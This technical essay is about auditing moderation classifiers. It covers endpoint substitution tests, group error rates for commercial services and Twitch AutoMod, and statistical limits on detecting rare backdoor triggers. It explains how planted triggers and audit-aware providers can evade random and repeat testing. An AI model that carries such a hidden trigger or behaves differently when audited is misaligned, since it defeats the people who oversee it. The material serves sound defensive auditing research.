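Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 honest endpoints and found a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on any of them. When a substitute wrote 10% of the answers, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the claimed model, served from its developer's own platform. With long answers, it caught that substitute no more than 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. The researchers didn't test a complete switch, which is what an ordinary upgrade usually involves.

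In Mei and colleagues' comparison, the rank-based test never caught a 10% substitution when given the same broad allowance for honest settings. This doesn't refute Zhu and colleagues, who asked the narrower question of whether a service matched one known configuration. An auditor of a classifier usually has the same question, since a changed default prompt could change the policy. The 26 endpoints exclude ten that Mei and colleagues classed as special, including one that openly adds its own system prompt. Their test flagged that endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. These flags would be a nuisance to someone checking only the model's identity, but would usefully warn an auditor who thought the prompt was unchanged.

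### When the service returns only a label

Neither test works on an endpoint that returns only a hard label. Both need a local copy of the claimed model, which the auditor can't get if the weights are private. They also need generated text to score, and a label such as "No violation" contains almost nothing to score. The operator may also have produced the label by applying a threshold to a number that the auditor never sees.

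Bruckner's method needs much less text. The auditor repeatedly asks a model for, for example, a random number between 1 and 100, and compares the distribution of answers with that of a trusted copy. With about 120 one-word queries, the method wrongly rejects genuine models and wrongly accepts others at the same rate, 10.6%. But it only works on models that answer questions. A moderation classifier would treat the request for a number as a post and label it "no violation", and Bruckner excluded moderation models from the study.

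What remains is to compare labels over time. Suppose the auditor has a large fixed pool of posts, and the old and new versions of a classifier disagree on 2% of them. If the auditor draws 150 posts at random, records the old version's labels and later sends the same posts to the new version, the chance of seeing no difference is

0.98^150 ≈ 0.048.

An auditor who tests 150 posts will miss the change about 5% of the time. To have the same chance of catching a disagreement on 0.2% of the pool, the auditor would need about 1,500 posts.

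The calculation assumes that each version always gives the same label to the same post. Many language model classifiers don't, so the auditor should first send the set twice in one sitting to measure the ordinary variation. Suppose 1% of labels differ between two such runs, and an update raises the figure to 3%. With 150 posts, the auditor would expect 1.5 differences without the update and 4.5 with it. An alarm set at five differences would go off by mistake about 2% of the time, but it would catch the update less than half the time. With 500 posts, an alarm set at ten differences would go off by mistake about 3% of the time and catch the update about 93% of the time.

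Chauvin and colleagues describe a cheaper monitoring method. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two tokens. They find these by sending very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer. Small changes to a model tend to make it settle on one answer. Each check then needs only five of these prompts, sent three times each. In tests on open models, the method detected even a single step of fine-tuning fairly well. When an altered model was compared with an unaltered one, the altered model had the higher change score 87% of the time.

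An auditor with only hard labels could adapt this by collecting posts whose label varies when the same text is submitted repeatedly. Chauvin and colleagues didn't test moderation labels, and about a quarter of the general-purpose endpoints they searched had no border inputs. The auditor would therefore have to check whether the classifier has any. A shift in how often these posts receive each label would be a reason to send the random set again. The shift wouldn't show how many ordinary posts the change affects, because the auditor chose these posts for being unstable.

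### Changes that a repeat set cannot detect

A new version that differs from the old one only on triggered inputs will pass every repeat set that lacks the trigger. On the platform where ten posts in a million contain the trigger, a random set of 150 posts has a 0.15% chance of including at least one that does. Sending the set every day doesn't improve those odds, because the posts are the same each time.

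Whether a repeat set can give any warning depends on how the trigger got into the system. If someone fine-tuned the model to plant a backdoor, the training probably changed its other behaviour slightly, and the labels on border inputs might change as a result. The auditor would then know that the model had changed, but would have no reason to suspect a trigger rather than routine maintenance. If someone instead added a phrase to an allowlist, every post without that phrase would get the same label as before, so no number of border inputs would help. A trigger that was already there on the first day would also produce no change to detect.

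Once an auditor has a candidate trigger, the paired tests for it belong in the repeat set.

### What the auditor knows beforehand

A provider may behave differently when it knows an audit is under way. In a commissioned audit, the provider knows who the auditor is and roughly when the tests will arrive.

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, study how far an auditor's own knowledge can protect against this. Their auditor tests whether a classifier gives the favourable label equally often to two groups of people. Before the audit, the auditor collects inputs with labels from an independent source and decides how much an honest classifier could plausibly disagree with those labels. During the audit, the auditor checks both the gap between the groups and the disagreement with the labels. If the classifier shows no gap but contradicts too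 many of the labels, the auditor has grounds for suspicion.

The auditor has to keep this knowledge private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a platform that knows what the auditor expects can always give answers that pass both checks, so a public benchmark offers no protection. The labels also have to be accurate enough that an honest platform would pass, and the researchers assume they are.

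Private labels gave only partial protection in their experiments, which used US census records and photographs of celebrities. A platform could hide a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points in how it treated the two groups. As the researchers increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 inputs, the difference a platform could hide shrank towards zero when the task was recognising a smile. In the other three cases, a platform could still hide some unfairness from the largest audits. Recognising a smile is easy, so honest classifiers agree closely with the labels and the auditor can set a strict limit on disagreement. The auditor has to tolerate more disagreement on harder tasks.

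Moderation is often hard. If honest classifiers get 10% of posts wrong, an auditor with 2,000 privately labelled posts has to tolerate about 200 disagreements, and a few altered answers would be hard to detect among them. But the experiments assume the worst case for the auditor, in which the platform receives all the test inputs at once and can recognise them. An auditor whose posts arrive among ordinary traffic should be better protected, though the paper doesn't measure by how much.

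Test inputs also stop being private once the auditor sends them, because the platform sees every input. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call for continuous auditing because a platform can change its model after a one-time audit. Continuous auditing conflicts with keeping the inputs private, since a repeat set is useful only if the auditor sends the same posts again. An auditor can divide the labelled posts in advance, repeating one part throughout and holding the rest back for later checks. The auditor can also compare the results with decisions that the platform logged before it learned of the audit, if the auditor can trust the logs.

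## Measuring ordinary errors across groups, languages and wordings

Once the auditor knows which system produces the labels, the next step is to measure how that system handles ordinary texts. A search for a trigger turns up many odd results, and the auditor can judge them only by comparing them with the classifier's normal behaviour. Suppose adding a phrase to 50 posts changes six labels. That result deserves a closer look if harmless phrases of the same length almost never change a label, but not if they usually change about five.

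This stage can also uncover conditional behaviour directly when the feature that changes the label is common, as the names of groups are.

### Two error rates for five services

In their audit of five commercial moderation services, Hartmann and colleagues measured over-moderation (the share of harmless texts that a service flags) separately from under-moderation (the share of hateful texts that it misses). Separate measures are useful because a trigger usually pushes labels in only one direction, and a single accuracy figure would combine both kinds of mistake.

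The texts came from four public datasets. Civil Comments contains fairly long reader comments, and HateXplain contains short, explicit posts. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and the partly machine-written ToxiGen concentrate on implicit hate, which insults a group through stereotypes, irony or coded language instead of slurs. Each cell below gives the share of harmless texts flagged, then the share of hateful texts missed.

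| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32% / 42% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9% / 53.4% | unclear |
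| Perspective API | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

(The published rates for OpenAI on ToxiGen, 5.6% and 33.2%, don't fit the rest of the results. On a set that is half hateful they imply an accuracy of about 81%, but the reported accuracy is 70.3%.)

Amazon's service missed 8% of the hateful texts in one dataset and 52% in another, so an error rate means little without a description of the texts used to measure it. The 8% figure may also make the service look better than it is. In *Watching the Watchers*, an earlier version of the audit, Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024) suspected that Amazon had trained its classifier on data published by Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that built Perspective. Civil Comments is also a Jigsaw dataset, and the only one of the four on which Perspective performed about as well as Jigsaw's documentation reports.

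Some of the mistakes come from the threshold rather than the model's scores. Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, yet its AUC there was 83%, which means that a randomly chosen hateful text had an 83% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful texts. An auditor who receives only hard labels can't tell whether the threshold is badly placed or the model ranks texts badly.

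Averages can also hide a near-total failure on one subject. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, of which 200 were hateful and 200 harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185. An auditor could hardly use texts like these to detect a trigger that produces "violation", because nearly all of them are flagged anyway, but would quickly notice a phrase that stopped them from being flagged.

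The datasets were designed to be about half hateful, a much higher share than in an ordinary comment section. Suppose 2% of a million daily posts are hateful and the classifier has the same error rates that Amazon's had on Civil Comments. It would flag about 18,400 hateful posts and 73,500 harmless ones, so four out of five flagged posts would be harmless. With this many ordinary errors, a reviewer who finds a harmless post in the removal queue has no reason to suspect a trigger.

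### Swapping words and scoring each word

A high error rate on texts about a group doesn't prove that the group's name causes the errors. The texts may be harder to classify, or the people who labelled them may have been biased. To test the effect of the name itself, Hartmann and colleagues took 34 pairs of neutral terms, each matching a term for a marginalised group with one for the dominant group, and swapped one for the other while leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. If "My neighbour is gay" scored 0.40 for hate and "My neighbour is straight" scored 0.10, the result would be 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30. A negative number means that the marginalised group's name raises the score relative to the dominant group's.

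The audit used 25,738 pairs built from simple sentence templates and 9,190 from HateXplain, or about 70,000 queries per service if every sentence needs its own query. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score on every service. The average difference, where a negative value means a higher score for the group's term, was −0.24 for the "gay" subgroup but only −0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. An auditor who looked only at the broader figure would have underestimated the effect on the "gay" subgroup. Terms for Latinx people often lowered the score compared with the term for white people. Most differences were larger on harmless sentences, since a sentence that already scores near 1 has little room to rise.

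The swaps didn't explain every error. Google's service had wrongly flagged many harmless texts about Muslims, but inserting the listed terms for Muslims did not raise its scores much. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that other words in those texts, such as "Islam", may have been responsible. A substitution test covers only the words on its list, so finding an unknown trigger requires the search methods described later.

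The result also depends on the swap changing only the group and not the rest of the sentence's meaning. A sentence that relies on a stereotype about one group may make no sense about another, so the researchers used mostly short, explicit statements. The word's position can also matter. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. An auditor who added a suspect word to the end of longer posts would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the word was harmless.

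To find which words drove the mistakes, Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides a score among the words of a text. It replaces different combinations of words with a placeholder, records the score each time, and calculates each word's average contribution. Although the researchers ran it only on misclassified texts from two datasets, they needed more than a million queries, and each of the slowest services took two weeks of continuous requests.

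Words such as "gay", "jews" and "hindu" pushed harmless texts towards "hate". For Google, 26 of the 50 strongest contributors were names for groups. Words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" helped hateful texts pass. Training data similar to HateXplain could explain why group names pushed texts towards "hate", because 85% of the HateXplain sentences containing the neutral group terms were labelled "hate speech".

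Two of the researchers then read about 2,000 of the misclassified texts, using the SHAP values as a guide. Implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of the hateful texts that went undetected, depending on the service. Counter-speech, which challenges hateful remarks and often repeats their vocabulary, made up 6% to 9% of the wrongly flagged texts. Slurs that members of the targeted group had reclaimed accounted for 10% of OpenAI's wrongly flagged texts and 6% of Amazon's, but none of Google's or Perspective's. These shares depend on what the datasets contain, so they don't give the probability that a service will remove a piece of counter-speech.

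The readers disagreed with the dataset's label or couldn't settle on an explanation for between 11% and 30% of the texts, depending on the service and the type of mistake. Some of the "errors" in the table are therefore disputes about what counts as hate, a problem that paired tests avoid.

### A deployed filter on Twitch

The live-streaming platform Twitch offers streamers AutoMod, which uses machine learning to hold back unwanted chat messages. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested it in December 2024 and January 2025. They created channels that only the research team could see, so that no bystander would have to read the hateful messages. One bot posted about 300,000 messages, a second recorded those that appeared in the chat, and a third received Twitch's notices about blocked messages, which named the offending fragment and a category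 such as racism. Twitch repeatedly banned the bots, and the researchers eventually created 30 developer accounts.

Some messages appeared in neither the chat nor the notices. Most contained particular slurs, and Shukla and colleagues suspect that an undocumented site-wide filter caught them before AutoMod could. About 55% of the hateful messages about sex, sexuality and gender disappeared this way, compared with 1.5% of the misogynistic ones. An auditor who recorded only whether a message appeared in the chat would have wrongly attributed these removals to AutoMod.

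At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages and let through 84% of the harmless ones. On two datasets of implicit hate, it caught only 6% to 7%. To test whether it relied on slurs, the researchers took 110 hateful messages it had missed, none containing a slur, and found that it blocked all of them once they replaced the name of the group with a slur for that group.

That result is hard to interpret alone, because a slur makes a message more hateful and a good filter might respond to it. In a second test, the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, write educational or empowering sentences using 20 sensitive terms. Twitch's guidelines allow some otherwise prohibited words when the empowering intent is clear, yet AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Together, the tests are good evidence that some words largely decide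 the label, regardless of context. They don't establish how often AutoMod blocks harmless messages in real chats, because the researchers deliberately chose sensitive terms and a model wrote the sentences.

Before any paired test, it is worth checking whether the classifier judges each message separately, as the researchers did with AutoMod. They sent 100 hateful messages, and AutoMod blocked 35. It blocked the same 35 when they mixed in 100 harmless messages and when they changed the order. AutoMod apparently judged each message separately and consistently, so a changed label in a paired test would be due to the changed word. If a classifier reads the preceding conversation, the first text of a pair could affect the label of the second, so the auditor would have to send them in separate conversations.

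### Other languages need their own baseline

Both audits used only English. Their results can't serve as a baseline for Spanish or Yoruba, where the classifier may make more mistakes and react more strongly to harmless edits.

Word swaps are harder to construct in some languages. In Spanish, replacing one noun with another can require a different article and adjective ending, so the two sentences differ in more than the name of the group. A fluent speaker has to check that both versions sound natural. If the auditor translates an English test set, they can't tell whether a changed label comes from the language or the translation.

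About 400 carefully checked texts are enough to measure a 10% error rate to within three percentage points. An auditor who wants that precision for each of eight groups in each of five languages needs 16,000 texts, or about a year of work at the rate of three hundred expert labels a week mentioned earlier. An auditor who mainly wants a baseline for paired tests only needs to make harmless edits to a few hundred texts in each language and count how many of the classifier's labels change. Someone has to check the edits, but nobody has to decide the correct labels.

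### Which of these systems still run

Several of the systems behind these figures have changed or will soon be unavailable. Hartmann and colleagues sent their queries between March and August 2024. They ran the error measurements and word swaps twice, about three months apart, and got consistent results, but this shows stability only over that period.

Perspective will shut down on December 31, 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat a test on it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* set February 2026 as the deadline for new access requests. To allow later study, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use the scores to compare texts already in the collection, but they can't swap a word and get a new score.

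Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024, a month before the audit began, and will retire it on March 15, 2027. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, the old service gave a yes-or-no result for each type of content and its AI classifiers supported only English, while its replacement has several levels of severity and supports multiple languages. The error rates measured on the old service are therefore not a reliable guide to those of its replacement.

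Amazon's toxicity detection remains available. It is not among the three features that AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* lists as closed to new customers, and AWS's *DetectToxicContent* still documents the request it accepts. However, Amazon could have replaced the underlying model without changing that request. OpenAI's moderation model "omni-moderation-2024-09-26" is dated after the audit's last queries, so the audit probably tested a predecessor. An auditor would have to check the versions of Google's service and AutoMod before reusing the figures for them, especially for AutoMod, because Shukla and colleagues reported their findings to Twitch before publication.

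The substitution lists and datasets will stay useful longer than the reported error rates, because an auditor can run them through a current language model classifier and measure its errors. Such a classifier may do better on implicit hate, since the language models that Shukla and colleagues prompted with Twitch's guidelines outperformed AutoMod. But a model that understands context better could still have learned to react to particular names.

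### Choosing queries to measure a gap

Repeating such audits after every update would take a lot of queries. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, propose a way to use fewer, called the Bounded Active Fairness Auditor, or BAFA. It estimates one number, the difference between a classifier's AUC on texts about one group and its AUC on texts about another:

gap = AUC(group A) − AUC(group B).

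The auditor starts with a pool of texts whose correct labels and groups are already known, then proceeds as follows:

1. The auditor sends the classifier a small sample that covers both groups and both labels, and records the scores.
2. The auditor trains small language models, called surrogates, to reproduce those scores within a set tolerance. Many different surrogates could do so. The auditor looks for the one with the largest gap and the one with the smallest, and treats everything between them as still possible.
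3. The auditor runs both surrogates on the texts not yet sent, which costs no queries, and sends the classifier the texts on which they disagree most.
4. The new scores rule out some surrogates, so the range of possible gaps narrows. The auditor repeats the search until half the width of the range is no more than the chosen precision, such as 0.02, and reports the midpoint.

In a test on Civil Comments, BAFA needed 144 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02, while stratified sampling, which draws texts at random from each group and label, needed 5,956. Most of the reduction came from the surrogates, because the method needed only 457 queries when the researchers used them with a stratified sample. Choosing the queries instead of sampling them reduced that number by about two thirds.

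The test was favourable to BAFA in some respects. The researchers created a severe gap of about 0.14 in the classifier by reversing training labels for texts about marginalised groups. The 144-query figure is also based on the known answer: it is when the average error over 20 runs fell below 0.02. A real auditor doesn't know the answer and has to wait for the range to narrow, which may take a different number of queries.

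GPT-4.1-mini was a more realistic target, with no gap built in by the researchers. They measured how well the model ranked biographies by occupation for men and women. BAFA needed 340 queries to reach a precision of 0.02, compared with 1,748 for stratified sampling, although it was less accurate than stratified sampling during the first 100 to 120 queries. At a precision of 0.05, the advantage shrank to 148 queries against 212. That comparison means little because the true gaps were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor who reported no gap would also have been within 0.05 of the truth.

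The reliability of the range depends on the surrogates. On Civil Comments it contained the true gap more than 95% of the time, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which is much larger than the surrogates and built differently. Hartmann and colleagues therefore advise treating the range in such cases as a practical guide, not a guarantee. BAFA also needs scores, so the tested version can't audit a service that returns only hard labels. It reduces the number of queries but not the amount of human labelling. The pool in the Civil Comments test contained about 50,000 comments that people had already labelled, and an auditor of a new policy or a less common language would rarely have anything similar.

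### How much room a narrow range leaves for a trigger

Suppose BAFA puts the gap between −0.02 and 0.02. The classifier could still have a trigger that works every time.

A group's AUC is an average over all pairs of one hateful and one harmless text. If a share *q* of the group's hateful texts contain a trigger, giving all of them the lowest possible score can reduce the AUC by no more than *q*. For a trigger in one text in 100,000,

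change in the gap ≤ 0.00001.

The precision of 0.02 is 2,000 times as large. A trigger could clear almost 2% of the hateful texts about one group and still move the gap by less than 0.02. If it affected both groups equally, it could be far more common and leave the gap unchanged.

Ajarra and Basu (2026) make the same point in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* about a different measure, the largest difference between groups' average labels. Disparities among inputs that hardly ever occur contribute very little to it. The measure is therefore reasonable for describing how a classifier treats groups overall, but poor at detecting rare triggers.

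Choosing queries on which the surrogates disagree doesn't help either. If a trigger occurs in one in 100,000 texts, a pool of 50,000 comments has only about a 39% chance of containing it. Even if the pool does contain a triggered text, the surrogates haven't been trained on the classifier's response to the trigger, so their predictions for that text aren't especially likely to differ. If BAFA's choices are unrelated to the trigger, the chance that 144 queries include a triggered text is about 0.14%. Even if they did include one, BAFA would only train its surrogates to reproduce the odd score, because it has no step in which a person reviews it.

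## What random testing can say about a rare behaviour

An auditor with no trigger in mind can send texts at random and count the failures. If there are none, the auditor can use the number of tests to put an upper limit on the failure rate. For a rare trigger, that limit is usually too high to rule the trigger out, and a classifier that makes ordinary mistakes will almost never get through the tests without a failure.

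### The bound after a run without failures

Suppose a share *p* of the texts in a stream would make the classifier fail, and the auditor draws *n* of them at random. Each text passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If some value of p would make a clean run less than 5% likely, then a clean run is good evidence that the true rate is lower than that. The borderline value satisfies

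(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If n random tests produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Random tests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows among a million posts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
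| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The trigger in the running example affects ten posts a day, so only the last row comes close to its rate. After 2,995 clean tests, the classifier could still have a hundred triggers, each as common as this one.

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, prove the same bound for audits that check whether a language model reveals a secret. They note that it applies to the average failure rate over the texts the auditor was sampling from, so a particular text could still fail every time. The bound also does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being safe, because that would also depend on how likely a fault was before the test.

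The auditor also has to fix the number of tests in advance. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, and an operator commissions runs of 2,995 tests until one comes back clean. Each run has about a 5% chance of passing, so the operator has about an even chance of getting a clean run within 14 attempts. An auditor who finds one failure in n tests should therefore keep the run and report a higher bound on the failure rate, about 4.7/n instead of 3/n.

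### How many texts it takes to meet a trigger

The same equation, with the trigger exposure ε in place of p, gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of including at least one trigger. If one text in 100,000 contains the trigger, the auditor needs the 300,000 texts mentioned earlier. A sample of that size contains three triggered texts on average, but has a one-in-twenty chance of containing none. The auditor has an even chance of encountering the first one within about 69,000 texts.

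Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives a convenient formula for planning. If the auditor accepts a probability η of missing the trigger, the sample size is

n = ln(1/η) / ε.

The theorem is worded as if detection required at least this many queries, but the proof shows only that this many are enough. For ε = 0.001 and η = 0.05, the formula gives 2,996 tests when 2,995 will do. The relative difference is larger for common triggers. If half of all texts contain the trigger, the formula gives six tests, but five have a 97% chance of including it. The formula is therefore safe for choosing a sample size, but it doesn't prove that a slightly smaller sample was inadequate. It also assumes independent draws. An auditor would learn much less from a thousand posts in one long argument than from a thousand taken from across the platform.

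Feng and Stiller's experiments indicate roughly how often a limited test misses something that is there. They fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, to memorise fictitious 16-character secrets and then to refuse requests for them. For each secret they built 4,096 prompts by combining eight choices for each of four features, such as the role the user claims and the form of answer requested. They ran every prompt, so they knew which ones leaked the secret.

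Of the 48 pairings of a secret with a fine-tuned model, 30 leaked on at least one prompt. On average, a random sample of 256 prompts would miss every leak in 41% of those 30 pairings. Most of the misses come from 13 pairings in which seven or fewer prompts leaked. When only one prompt leaks, an auditor needs to test 3,892 of the 4,096 prompts to have a 95% chance of including it. These results are consistent with the bound, which still allows up to 46 leaking prompts in the full set if 256 randomly chosen prompts all pass.

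### Thirty thousand ordinary mistakes

Feng and Stiller knew the secret, so they could detect a failure by searching each answer for it. An auditor of a classifier has no such test. A wrong label is not enough to reveal hidden behaviour, because the classifier in the running example also mislabels 10% of ordinary posts. The chance that 100 random posts are all labelled correctly is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. The auditor will therefore have wrong labels to explain long before encountering a trigger.

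The 300,000 random texts that are likely to include the trigger also contain about 30,000 ordinary errors. The trigger causes about three errors on average. The 95% is the chance that the file contains a triggered text, not the chance that anyone notices it. A reviewer who reads 500 of the errors at random has about a 5% chance of reading even one of the three. Reading all 30,000 might not help either, because a single triggered error looks like any other mistake.

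Some triggered texts do not even count as errors. Suppose the target label is "no violation" and 2% of posts break the rules. If the trigger is no more common in those posts than elsewhere, then 98% of triggered posts get the label they deserved anyway. The auditor would need about 15 million random posts, instead of 300,000, for the same chance of including one that the trigger caused the classifier to mislabel. (Someone exploiting a backdoor would put the trigger in posts that break the rules, which would make errors more frequent but would also mean that older posts were a poor guide.)

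Triggered errors are easier to notice in text that should be easy to classify. Suppose the classifier misses one in 10,000 blatant threats. A sample of 300,000 such threats would contain about 30 ordinary misses and, if the trigger is as common there as elsewhere, about three triggered ones. Someone could read all 33 and look for anything odd about each. Collecting 300,000 blatant threats is difficult, however. An operator may have that many in its archive of removed posts, but that archive leaves out the posts that a trigger caused the classifier to label "no violation".

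Errors can also stand out because they have something in common, such as a word. Suppose the 300,000 texts contain 20,000 different words that each appear in exactly three texts. If errors were independent, a non-trigger word would have a 0.1^3 chance of appearing only in misclassified texts, so about 20 such words would do so by chance. A trigger word that appeared three times and always worked would be listed with them. The auditor could shorten the list by checking the direction of the errors. If ordinary errors are split evenly between the two directions, only two or three of the non-trigger words would have all their errors in the same direction as the trigger's. Paired tests could then determine which word mattered.

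This calculation understates the difficulty. Real errors cluster by subject, so a rare word from a difficult subject would often look like a trigger when it isn't one. The auditor also needs correct labels for all 300,000 texts, and has to count the feature that triggers the behaviour. Counting single words would not reveal a trigger made of two common words, or one that depends on style.

An auditor can compare near-duplicate messages to look for hidden conditions without knowing the correct labels. People repost messages with small changes. If the classifier removes 40 copies of a message but leaves up the one with an extra phrase, that phrase is worth a paired test, whether or not the message broke the rules. Random sampling rarely picks up two copies of the same message, so the auditor would have to search the logs for them.

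### Exposure in testing and exposure in service

These sample sizes depend on how often the trigger appears in the texts the auditor draws from, which may differ from how often it appears in use. Srivastava writes ε for the exposure in testing and δ for the exposure in service. In one of the paper's examples, the makers of a self-driving car test it on data with very little snow and then sell it to someone who lives where it snows all winter.

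Suppose a vendor tests a classifier on general comments, of which one in 100,000 names a certain coffee machine. The vendor then sells the classifier to a forum for owners of that machine, where a fifth of posts name it. If the name is a trigger, its rate is ε = 0.00001 in testing and δ = 0.2 on the forum. The vendor could run 10,000 random tests and have only about a 10% chance of including the name, yet a fifth of the forum's posts would trigger the hidden behaviour.

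Srivastava proves a lower limit on how wrong an auditor's estimate of the harm in service can be in such a case. After *m* random tests, whatever method the auditor uses,

worst-case expected error ≥ (δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m.

Here L is the difference between the average harm on texts with the trigger and on texts without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Worst case" means that the auditor doesn't know whether the classifier is safe or has the trigger, and the limit applies to whichever of the two the method handles worse. With 10,000 tests and L = 1, the forum example gives

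(0.2 / 4) × 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.05 × 0.905 ≈ 0.045.

So the auditor's estimate of the share of posts that go wrong will be off by at least 4.5 percentage points on average.

The argument compares two classifiers that give identical answers except on texts with the trigger. About 90% of the time, none of the 10,000 tests contains the trigger, so the auditor sees the same results from both and has to report the same estimate, although one causes no harm on the forum and the other mislabels a fifth of the posts. The bound from the general proof is loose by about a factor of two. For this pair, the auditor does best by reporting about 0.095 after seeing no trigger, which gives an expected error of about 0.095 for either classifier.

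Setting L to 1 slightly overstates the problem for the running example. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of ordinary posts and on every triggered post, L is 0.9 and the bound falls to 0.041. More tests also lower the bound, to 0.0025 at 300,000 tests. But Srivastava assumes an auditor who can tell a triggered output from a normal one. Extra tests help less when the auditor can't distinguish the trigger's effect from an ordinary mistake.

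Srivastava also assumes that the auditor cannot sample from the service at all. Being able to sample removes much of the difficulty. Fourteen random posts from the coffee forum have about a 96% chance of including the machine's name. Customers therefore have a strong reason to test a classifier on their own posts, even if the vendor has already tested it on many more. Such testing won't protect them against someone who planted a backdoor and waits until after the audit to use it, since ε can then be zero while δ is whatever that person chooses.

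The theorem shows what follows if a classifier has a trigger of this kind. It doesn't estimate how many classifiers have one, and Srivastava says that the worst-case models in the proofs need not resemble typical trained ones.

### Choosing each test in light of the last

An auditor doesn't have to draw texts at random. Someone who notices a strange label can send similar texts and follow the lead. For auditors who choose their queries this way, Srivastava proves a different limit:

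worst-case expected error ≥ (εL / 4) × (1 − mε).

The proof places the trigger at random among all possible texts, so that each new text has a chance ε of containing it, regardless of what the auditor has already learned. An auditor who makes m queries therefore has at most an mε chance of finding the trigger, whatever their strategy. For 10,000 queries and ε = 0.00001, that limit is 10%.

But scattering the trigger also makes it as rare in service as in testing, on average, so the auditor can misjudge the harm only slightly. With these figures the bound is about 0.000002, compared with 0.045 for random tests on the forum example. The two theorems don't combine to show that no auditor, however clever, could detect a trigger that affects a fifth of all posts, and Srivastava doesn't claim that they do. Under a standard but unproven cryptographic assumption, Srivastava does show that a model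 could respond to a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and that no auditor with realistic computing power could tell this model from a safe one, even if every text in service carried the code.

A one-word trigger, by contrast, works in many different texts, so an auditor can try each of 50,000 words directly instead of waiting for the right one to turn up in 300,000 random posts. The directed searches described later all rely on some structure of this kind.

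Feng and Stiller, whose prompts also had structure, tested whether feedback helped. One method tracked which features appeared in leaking prompts and favoured them in later choices. With 256 prompts, it typically found about 28% of the leaking prompts, compared with 6% for random choice. But it missed the leak in about 43% of the leaking cases, no better than random choice. This kind of feedback can't guide the search until a prompt leaks, and finding that first leak is the main difficulty when the trigger is rare.

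If the auditor assumes nothing about structure, only a complete test gives certainty. Feng and Stiller prove this by supposing that the auditor has tested all but one of a finite set of inputs and seen no failure. A system that fails only on the last input would have given the same answers as one that never fails, so the auditor cannot tell them apart. Verifying the word-list claim described earlier therefore takes all million queries. A complete test of longer texts is impossible, since there are about 10^470 ways to arrange 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000.

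Even a complete test covers only the conditions in which the auditor ran it. Feng and Stiller ran all their prompts twice, in batches of eight and one at a time. One secret leaked on a single prompt in the batched run and on none in the one-at-a-time run. The models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling wasn't the cause. A classifier that handles posts in batches might misclassify a particular post only when certain other posts are in the same batch.

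### When harmless changes also flip labels

Testing 50,000 words one by one takes more queries when harmless words also change some labels. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, study this problem for reinforcement learning policies, which are rules that choose an action in each situation. Their auditor tries to determine whether one of M candidate triggers is real. Each query to a candidate returns a random answer, and the answers from a real trigger follow a slightly different distribution.

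They prove that any reliable test needs a number of queries on the order of M/β, even if the auditor chooses each query in light of the earlier ones. The quantity β measures how much one query to the real trigger helps to distinguish it from a harmless candidate. If a harmless candidate changes the label with probability p₀ and the real trigger does so with probability p₁, then

β = p₀ ln(p₀/p₁) + (1 − p₀) ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)).

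The result applies to classifiers only by analogy, with words as the candidates and ordinary label changes as the noise. If a harmless word changes 10% of labels and the trigger changes 90%, β is about 1.76. The proof then implies that an auditor testing 50,000 words needs at least 25,000 queries to keep the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of a miss to no more than a third. If the trigger changes only 15% of labels, β drops to about 0.011 and the minimum rises to about 4.1 million queries.

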